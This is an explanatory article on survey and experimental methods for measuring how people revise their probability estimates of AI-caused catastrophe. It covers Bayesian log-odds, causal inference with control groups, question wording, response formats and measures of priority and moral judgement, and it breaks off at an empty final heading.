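# Experimental designs for measuring how people update beliefs about AI existential risk

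## What these studies measure and the ideas they rest on

Belief-updating studies of AI existential risk are surveys and experiments in which researchers ask people how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe for humanity, show them information, and ask again. The information can be an essay, a film, a table of expert forecasts or an opponent's arguments in a debate. Researchers want to know which kinds of information change people's estimates, by how much, and whether the change was a reasonable response to what they learned. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, pointed out that people debating AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, yet few state the probability they start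 from.

In the basic design, a participant states a probability (the prior), receives or picks a text, and then states a probability again (the posterior). The change between them is the update. The researcher then compares that update with the updates of people who read a different text or none, or with the update that probability theory would require. Most of the difficulty is in this comparison, because an update has many possible causes.

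Some studies repeat the loop several times. In the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of specialists and generalists. The organisers next merged the teams so that specialists and generalists had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage.

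The generalists in that tournament were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those earlier questions resolved within a year or two, and asked, for example, who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost or whether protests would break out. Researchers recruit superforecasters to balance specialists, who know more about AI but seldom have a comparable forecasting record. No one knows whether skill at such short-term questions carries over to forecasts for 2100.

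### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The definition in *Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that the simpler definition, extinction alone, is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity must die out eventually, and a late extinction is not a disaster of the relevant kind. Extinction also need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace us. The definition is too narrow because it excludes cases that seem about as bad, such as a war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence or an oppressive regime that uses advanced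 technology to take permanent control of the world. One of the broader definitions she considers is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

The non-extinction case that comes up most often with AI is disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future to AI systems, or to a few humans who command them, while billions may go on living. Mass death differs from both extinction and disempowerment because humanity can recover from it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, separates endurable disasters from terminal ones for this reason. The tournament's organisers defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, whether or not recovery follows. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that nothing in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and the Mongol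 conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people but did so over decades.

Researchers have to turn these ideas into questions with definite answers, and their definitions vary. In the tournament, "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from a later Forecasting Research Institute project between people who disagreed about AI, gives a definition with two parts, extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Comfortable but permanent captivity under AI rule satisfies neither part. The project also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the Institute notes that some participants might not regard this as bad.

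Suppose someone assigns probabilities to three mutually exclusive outcomes: 2% to AI killing everyone, 8% to permanent disempowerment with few deaths, and 5% to a temporary AI disaster that kills a fifth of humanity. This person would answer 2% if asked about extinction, 10% if asked about existential catastrophe in the broad sense, and 7% if asked about deaths above 10% of humanity. An essay on gradual loss of control might double the 8% without changing the 2%, and a researcher who had asked only about extinction would conclude that the essay had no effect.

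### Evidence, odds and log-odds

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

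The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With prior odds of 1 to 19 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the posterior odds are 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 of which end in catastrophe. A warning sign appears in 60% of the catastrophic futures and 20% of the others, so it is three times as likely in the catastrophic ones. The sign therefore appears in 30 catastrophic futures and 190 others. For someone who sees it, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 30 out of 220, or 13.6%.

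Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, wherever a person starts. In percentage points the same evidence can look enormous or negligible:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
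| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 13.6% | 8.6 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 1.10 |

A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has responded to the evidence about as much as an undecided person who goes from 50% to 75%, because both have roughly tripled their odds, even though the second moved more than a hundred times as far in percentage points. A one-point rise requires a likelihood ratio of about 11 from a prior of 0.1%, but only 1.04 from a prior of 50%. Log-odds are therefore the natural scale for testing whether people responded alike to the same information. Percentage points still matter when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. A practical defect of log-odds is that an answer of exactly 0% corresponds to minus infinity, which no finite evidence can move.

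### What it means for a text to change a forecast

Bayes' rule concerns how far a belief should move. Whether a text moved it at all is a causal question, which statisticians answer by imagining two forecasts for each person: the one they would give after reading the text, Y(1), and the one they would give at the same moment without having read it, Y(0). The text's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both forecasts, a problem that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with a patient called Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see the four years and never learn about the one.

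A first forecast looks like a way around the problem, since the researcher has a number from the same person without the text. But that number comes from an earlier moment. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, defines an effect as a comparison of both outcomes at one and the same time. Four invented participants show what difference this makes. The table gives the answers that an all-knowing observer would see:

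| Participant | First forecast | Second forecast without the text | Second forecast with the text | Effect of the text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 4% | 6% | 9% | 3 |
| C | 10% | 12% | 20% | 8 |
| D | 25% | 28% | 33% | 5 |
| Average | 10% | 12% | 16% | 4 |

If all four read the text, their average forecast rises from 10% to 16%, and a researcher who compares only before and after will attribute all 6 points to the text, though 2 would have come without it. Perhaps a company announced a new model between the two questions, or the participants thought again about a probability they had never estimated before. Recruiting people for their extreme first answers adds another distortion, because an extreme answer often partly reflects a slip or a passing mood, and the next answer tends to move back toward the person's usual view. The tournament's four stages have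 this weakness as a test of persuasion because every team deliberated, so no group forecast again without discussion.

Random assignment provides the missing comparison. Suppose the researcher picks two of the four people by lot to read the text, then compares the readers' average second forecast with that of the other two. Six draws are possible. If A and B read, the difference is −14.5 points; if C and D read, it is +22.5. Both are far from the true average effect, but the average over all six equally likely draws matches it exactly, at 4 points. The draw doesn't depend on how worried people are or how easily a text would sway them, so neither group is systematically more worried or easier to sway. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) states the general condition formally as statistical independence between who gets the treatment and the potential outcomes. This condition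 is enough to estimate the average effect, but not the individual effects.

With only four people, the result depends mostly on who is drawn into which group, so real studies need many more. If the researcher compares the two groups' changes from their first forecasts instead of their final answers, the six draws give results between 0.5 and 7.5 points, still with an average of 4. Asking for a first forecast (the prior) therefore makes the estimate steadier, and comparing with the group that did not read removes the drift.

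If participants choose whether to read the text, and C and D, who were the most worried to begin with, are the ones who read it, the assignment that gave +22.5 occurs every time. Recruiting more people like them will not correct the error. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes a perfect doctor who gives each patient whichever treatment suits that patient best. Comparing treated with untreated patients is then misleading about the treatment's average effect.

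The 4-point figure is the average effect of this text, compared with no text, on these four people. It doesn't show that the text had no effect on A and moved C by 8 points. The exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate, including for whom, is called the estimand. A researcher could choose a different estimand, such as the median effect, the effect among people who began below 5%, or the average change in log-odds, and should decide which to use before looking at the data.

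The table also assumes that each person's answer depends only on what that person read. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, point out that if everyone's treatment can affect everyone else, each of N participants has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two. In an online discussion among twenty people, each person has more than a million potential outcomes. This is why researchers who study debate usually have to compare whole groups. Every version of the experiment also measures only the answers people give, so participants who guess that the researcher hopes for a higher number, and supply one, will raise the estimated effect without having changed their minds.

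### Four difficulties of the subject

These tools work for any belief, but beliefs about AI catastrophe are harder to study. One difficulty is that the outcome cannot be checked in time. Most participants will be dead before a forecast for 2100 can be checked, and a forecast whose definition requires a million years of collapse can never be checked in practice. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Bostrom observes that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect. Researchers usually reward honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule (a payment under which stating one's true probability earns the most on average), which needs an outcome to score against. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that questions that resolve soon allow rigorous scoring but may have little bearing on the long-run risk, while questions that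 clearly bear on it may take decades to resolve.

The probabilities may also be tiny. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. People have little practice with probabilities below 1%, and Karger and colleagues point to an old finding from psychology that people give too much weight to a near-zero probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise neglect it. Asking for a first estimate may therefore change the belief it is meant to record. A scale of whole percentages would also show no update for a sceptic who quadrupled their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%, because both round to 0%.

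Nobody knows how strong the evidence is. A doctor can look up how often a test is positive in people with a disease and in people without it, and divide to get a likelihood ratio. No such records exist for the argument that highly capable AI systems would resist being switched off. To assign it a likelihood ratio, someone would have to judge how much more probable it is that such a persuasive argument would exist in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one, and informed people can differ about that by a large factor. An unchanged forecast can therefore be interpreted in more than one way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, contrast Bayesian agents, who examine the evidence methodically, with people of limited rationality who look for confirmation of what they already think. A Bayesian who finds an argument weak, or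 has met it before, should not change their forecast, but someone who never took the argument seriously won't change theirs either, so the forecasts alone can't distinguish the two.

Finally, people outside an experiment choose what they read, and those who finish a long article on AI risk were mostly curious or worried already. An experiment that randomly assigns the article measures its effect on everyone in the sample, including many who would never have opened it. The effect on people who would seek it out may be larger if they read more carefully, or smaller if they already know the arguments. To estimate that effect, researchers need designs that record whether people choose to read the article as well as how their beliefs change.

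## Asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe

A participant's first forecast depends partly on how the researcher asks for it. The researcher chooses an outcome, a date by which it must happen, any assumption the participant must accept, and the form of the answer. Some of these choices change what the question means, so one person can give two different answers without contradiction, but others change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. In one survey, the same members of the public put the chance of human extinction at 5% and later at about 1 in 15 million.

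### One sample, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that survey alongside its 2022 tournament. Williams notes that it recruited several hundred college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, and its experts had put it at 6%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the experts had added anything, since strangers from the internet had given much the same numbers.

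The Institute then asked the same people again, with two changes. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also had them fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

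The odds people gave for an AI catastrophe fell by a factor of about 600,000. Under Bayes' rule, a fall that large would require about twelve independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable in a safe world as in one headed for catastrophe. The Institute had given them no evidence about AI. In the tournament itself, Karger and colleagues report, four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

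The comparison can't show whether the change in format or the examples lowered the answers. Participants were also answering for the second time, which may have affected their answers. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples, and "1 in X" with examples. If the examples were responsible, people who saw them would give lower answers than people who didn't, in either format.

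A later run suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. The Institute cut the rarest events from the list, and several participants picked the lowest number that remained. Karger said these participants might be badly calibrated, or they might be using the lowest number to express that the risk is very small. If the second interpretation is right, "1 in 30 million" means something like "very unlikely", and it makes little sense to calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Percentages have the same problem. Karger paraphrased from memory an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the probability at about 15%.

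There is no good reason to assume that either format is the accurate one. Examples can also raise answers. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he mentioned that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the figure he remembered, around 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger did not claim to know whether examples help on average. But questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which format gives the most accurate small probabilities. In 2024 an experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were doing better than others. Avital Morris, writing with the Institute, describes another method being tested, in which people only judge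 whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike. It is still a guess that the format that works best for questions about lightning also works best for questions about AI.

Williams reports that the graduates also answered two further questions about extinction, giving a median year of 2500 and a median of 9 billion people still to be born. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take only until the early 2090s. The percentage and the year are roughly compatible. If the yearly risk is constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 gives humanity an even chance of lasting about a thousand years, whereas a chance of 1 in 15 million gives it an even chance of lasting about 800 million years. Real risk need not be constant, but it's hard to think of a single belief that would produce all four answers.

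### The outcome, the date and the assumption

Researchers often ask about two outcomes at once. In an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A joint question saves time and comes close to the philosophers' idea of an existential catastrophe, but it can hide changes in belief that a study of updating is meant to measure. Suppose a reader assigns 8% to extinction and 2% to disempowerment, then swaps the two numbers after reading an essay arguing that AI systems would have more use for powerless humans than for dead ones. The reader's joint answer would stay at 10%.

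The date in the question can affect answers even more than the outcome. In the Institute's later project with people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including one in which AI caused the human population to fall by at least half and wellbeing to drop greatly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group gave 40% on that question and the sceptics 30%.

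If the sceptics' 0.1% by 2100 reflected a constant yearly risk, it would grow to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years, far short of the 30% they gave. So they either expected most of the danger to come after 2100 or thought the outcomes added to the definition were much more likely than extinction. At a constant yearly risk, the concerned group's 25% would grow to about 98%, but they gave 40%, even with the wider definition. They evidently expected the danger to be concentrated in this century. Karger concluded that the two groups disagreed strongly about timing. If a researcher had asked only about 2100, it would have looked as though one group worried about AI and the other didn't.

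An article about rapid progress in AI could raise someone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 without changing their estimate for 2100, because they already expected the technology to arrive eventually. Asking about both dates would let researchers distinguish a belief that catastrophe will come sooner from a belief that it is more likely to happen at all.

There are also two ways to ask about time, and people answer them differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' first poll of AI researchers, conducted in 2016, tested both. Some questions fixed the years, and respondents gave the probability of an event within 10, 25 or 50 years. Others fixed the probability, and respondents named the year by which the event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability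 over time, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, and the researchers averaged the two versions. Averaging is reasonable for a poll, but it would not fix the problem in a before-and-after study that used one version first and the other second, because the switch alone could produce an apparent change in belief.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions built into the question, which are easy to overlook. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development, and the median after the event among 89 matched participants was 70%. This figure isn't comparable with the AI researchers' 5%, both because the groups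 differ and because it is conditional on unimpeded development. For example, an attendee might put the risk at 70% if development is unimpeded and 5% if governments intervene, with a 30% chance that they don't. Their overall forecast would then be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5%, or 24.5%. Attendees may also have disagreed about what counts as an impediment, since some might include a safety law and others nothing short of a ban.

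If a catastrophe requires some powerful kind of AI, the overall probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(the AI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built)

Someone who sees a 25% chance that advanced AI will be built, and a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it is, has an overall forecast of 5%. An article arguing that such AI is coming might double the first probability, while one arguing that it would be hard to control might double the second. Either change would raise the overall forecast to 10%. A researcher who asks only for the overall forecast therefore can't tell which belief changed, and one who asks only for the conditional forecast will see no effect from the first article. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they had to assume that transformative or human-level AI would exist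 by 2070.

### Whether the question suggests the danger

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions gave no mechanism for human extinction and were unclear about what the imagined AI could do, or when.

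Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask the question, but asking it may still raise the estimates people give. The graduates' two answers suggest that many people have no settled number in mind and so have to rely on cues, such as receiving a survey about extinction from an organisation known for its interest in extinction. Adding a mechanism to the question, as van Erven's complaint might suggest, would not solve this, because a vivid story about how AI kills everyone is itself an argument, and participants would see it before giving their "prior".

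Some researchers ask about human extinction without naming AI, so the question doesn't suggest it as a cause. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes an open question in which people list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The Observatory counts people as aware if they list AI, and it accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". Rethink Priorities (2024) put a similar question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain.

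An open question about threats to humanity records which threats come to mind rather than how probable participants think they are. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity, but lists only nuclear war, pandemics and climate change because they fear those more, is counted as unaware of the risk from AI. After reading an article on AI, the same person will probably list it, perhaps only because they have just read about it. The open question works best as a supplement to asking for a probability, and it has to come before any question about AI, since an earlier mention would prompt participants to list it.

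The framing objection is weaker for an experiment with a comparison group. If everyone answers the same question, its suggestion of danger raises the forecasts of both readers and non-readers, so much of that effect cancels out when the two groups are compared. The objection is still serious for any headline about how worried people are.

### Rounding, 50% and the bottom of the scale

When asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, most people round to a multiple of five or ten, or give a small number such as 1% or 2%. Someone who answers 10% may mean anything from about 7% to 13%, so a text that moves them from 8% to 12% may leave their answer unchanged. Another reader who moves from 14% to 16% and rounds to the nearest ten appears to have jumped from 10% to 20%. In a large sample these errors partly cancel, except near zero, where answers have little room to be too low.

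A 50% answer is hard to interpret because many people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tries to prevent this by telling respondents before they start that 50% means the event is equally likely to happen or not, and that 0% means it will certainly never happen. Such instructions probably help, but they don't give respondents who have no idea another way to say so.

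People who answer 50% because they have no idea can greatly distort an average. Suppose 80 people out of 100 answer 2% and the other 20 answer 50% for this reason, so the average is 11.6%. All of them then read an essay arguing that the risk is serious. The 80 move to 4%. Ten of the other 20 form a view for the first time and answer 10%, while the remaining ten still answer 50%. The essay has made 80 people more worried and nobody less worried, yet the average has fallen to 9.2%. The median has doubled from 2% to 4%, but medians can also mislead. Rethink Priorities reports that in an earlier US survey about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

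Answers near that 1% are close to the bottom of a percentage scale, where small differences in the answer are large differences in the odds. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares forecasting extinction with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania can still rule out both 20 billion people and ten thousand, which leaves about five orders of magnitude. A probability of extinction has no such natural limits, and a slider marked in whole percentages adds a limit at 1% that is unrelated to the subject.

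Ranges are coarser still. If a survey offers seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and over 95%), a sceptic whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 4% after reading an essay stays in the lowest range, and the survey records no change.

| Response format | Answer before | Answer after | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry, decimals allowed | 0.1% | 4% | Odds 42 times as high |
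| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 | Odds 42 times as high |
| Slider in whole percentages | 0% | 4% | A rise of unknown size in the odds |
| Seven ranges | Under 5% | Under 5% | No change |

A likelihood ratio of 42 would take an undecided person from 50% to nearly 98%, from the middle range to the top one. Somebody who drifts from 19% to 21% crosses a boundary and counts as having updated, though their odds rose by only 13%. The seven ranges are worst at recording changes among sceptics, the people an essay on AI risk would most need to persuade. Finer ranges at the bottom would help, but a list with half its options below 1% would also suggest to participants that such a low answer is normal.

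The "1 in X" format lets participants express very small probabilities, but people misread it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may judge by the size of the denominator and think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance. A participant who makes this mistake and becomes more worried will type a larger X, and the researcher will record an update in the wrong direction. The paper recommends giving the same number in more than one format. After a participant types "1 in 500", for example, the survey can automatically show "0.2%, or 2 in every 1,000" and ask whether that is what they meant.

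Asking people to mark their probability on a line also has problems. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to have medical experts mark their probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts felt uncomfortable because the line had so few reference points, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them in a way that looked neat.

Even with free entry, some people answer exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, reports that between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on four extinction questions were zero, and that most of the zeros came from superforecasters. The analysis excluded them when calculating typical values, which is understandable because a single zero makes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n forecasts) zero. In a study of updating, however, excluding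 them removes the firmest sceptics from the sample. Researchers could instead replace each zero with a small number, but the size of the measured update then depends heavily on the number they choose. When someone moves from 0% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold if zero is replaced with 0.1%, and about ten-thousandfold if it is replaced with 0.0001%.

### Uncertainty about the probability

An answer of 10% can come from someone who has studied the question for years or from someone who made up the number a moment ago. Researchers who want to distinguish these cases usually add a confidence rating, as Kestin and Soares did. A rating is quick to give, but "fairly confident" has no fixed meaning, and participants may think the rating is about their knowledge of AI, the number they gave, or whether a catastrophe will happen.

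An interval is more exact. The tournament's forecasters gave intervals for the year of human extinction, and Williams reports a superforecaster median of the year 15,000 with a 90% interval from 2250 to 1,640,000. The meaning of such an interval is clear because the year will one day have a value. But a catastrophe either happens by 2100 or doesn't, and nobody will ever observe its "true probability", so an interval from 1% to 20% is better understood as how far the person's forecast might move if they learned more. That is useful to a researcher who is about to give them something to read. If a participant gives that interval and later forecasts 15%, they had already considered the new forecast possible.

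In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes going beyond single probabilities. He asks the reader to imagine having seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides and rules it out on only two, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

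For AI, Lohn proposes recording three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is then C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. The die example becomes [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In his examples, a single probability corresponds to C/(C + N), the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe. A forecast of 25% could therefore come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where there is no ignorance and catastrophe is 25% plausible, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the person knows almost nothing and catastrophe is 99.7% plausible.

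This matters for experiments because reading can reduce a participant's ignorance without changing their probability. Suppose a participant starts at [0.05, 0.15, 0.80], reads a thorough and even-handed report, and ends at [0.20, 0.60, 0.20]. Their probability is 25% both times, so the usual measure would detect no change. Recording Lohn's three numbers would capture the drop in ignorance from 80% to 20%.

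In practice, he suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He presumes that people will give a lower number for their certainty of catastrophe than for its probability, which a survey could easily test. A more basic doubt is whether ordinary participants can answer these questions at all. People who give 5% or 1 in 15 million depending on the format may give equally unstable values for Belief and Plausibility, and with three unstable numbers, a study is more likely to find a change in at least one. The extra answers are a useful supplement, but a single probability is still needed to compare people's updates with Bayes' rule and to weigh the risk against the cost of preventing it.

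### A question for a before-and-after study

A study that compares people's forecasts before and after they read a text needs a question whose meaning stays the same. One candidate is "What is the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2101?" A second question, with the same deadline, would cover permanent loss of human control without extinction. A calendar date keeps the deadline fixed, whereas "in the next 100 years" would end later if the question were repeated months afterward. The question contains no assumption about how AI develops. Participants can separately estimate how likely powerful AI is to exist by that date and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did, so the researcher can see which estimate the text changed.

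It seems best to let participants type their own probability, with decimals allowed, and then show it back in a second format for them to confirm. Anyone who enters exactly 50% should get a follow-up that offers "I have no idea" as an alternative, and anyone who enters zero should be asked whether they mean impossible or merely very unlikely. The researcher should decide how to treat zeros before seeing the data. If the survey includes examples of rare events, participants must see the same ones both times they are asked. Showing the examples only with the second question could accidentally reproduce the Institute's result, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the change in answers to the text.

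Researchers who keep the response format constant still have to choose one. They could randomly assign half the participants to answer in percentages and half in "1 in X", and keep each person in the same format throughout. They should compare the two groups in log-odds, because even a doubling from 1 in 30 million would look negligible in percentage points. If an essay doubles the odds in both groups, its effect probably doesn't depend on the format. If only the percentage group updates, researchers should report the result as the essay's effect on people who answer in percentages.

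## Measuring concern, priority and support for action

In many surveys about AI risk, researchers ask how worried people are, how much priority governments should give the risk, how bad extinction would be, or whether people would support and pay for countermeasures, but never ask for a probability. All of these measures can be mistaken for a single "concern about AI", but reading a text can change one without changing the others.

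Support for a countermeasure depends on how much people think it would help. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and expects a treaty to halve it thinks the treaty would remove half a percentage point of risk. So does someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the treaty to cut it by a twentieth. An essay arguing that treaties work could increase both people's support without changing their estimates of the risk.

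### When the probability moves and the priority doesn't

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report an experiment in which this separation appeared. They randomly assigned 568 Americans to either no training or 10–15 minutes of training in expected value (the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be). One exercise involved a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. All participants then estimated the probability of human extinction this century from any cause, and chose how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other issues, such as healthcare. The scale for these choices ran from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction).

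The median probability was 12% without training and 5% with it, but the average priority was almost identical, at −0.68 and −0.69. With roughly 280 people in each group, the data rule out a difference in priority much larger than a quarter of a point. It is unclear why the probability was lower with training, but practising on an unlikely volcanic eruption may have suggested low numbers.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the larger stakes of extinction obvious. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. Again, the two groups gave extinction similar priority (0.64 against 0.54, a difference that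 could easily be due to chance).

People may not work out their priorities from probabilities at all. In an earlier survey of 185 Americans by the same team, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to deserve that priority, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. Those percentages add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample must have given both answers.

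People can easily agree that an issue matters when they don't have to give anything up for it. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Kestin and Soares report that 96% of respondents agreed after the Harvard event that AI existential risk should be a global priority, but this figure is hard to interpret because agreeing didn't require a trade-off.

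### How bad extinction would be

Moral judgement is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it seems obvious that everyone thinks extinction would be terrible. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a series of experiments based on a harder question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead.

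People who think mainly about the victims should choose the first difference, since it involves four times as many deaths, while people who think mainly about humanity's lost future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from the smaller disaster. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the outcomes. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, survivors eventually enjoyed a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad:

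| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public, all the differences from the control version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. The reminder more than doubled the share in Britain, though it contained no information about how likely extinction was.

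Participants who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order were never asked the second question. Their number varied between versions, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable, which weakens the analysis. The British result for the reminder holds even in the worst case, though. If all 44 people dropped from the control group would have found extinction uniquely bad, and none of the 55 dropped from the reminder group would have, the shares would be 37% in the control group and 39% in the reminder group.

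Essays on AI risk often combine an argument that catastrophe is likely with a description of the future it would destroy. If readers then donate more, the description alone may be responsible. A researcher can check this by asking participants Parfit's question as well as how likely they think catastrophe is, or by assigning some of them a version of the essay without the description.

### Agreement scales and rankings

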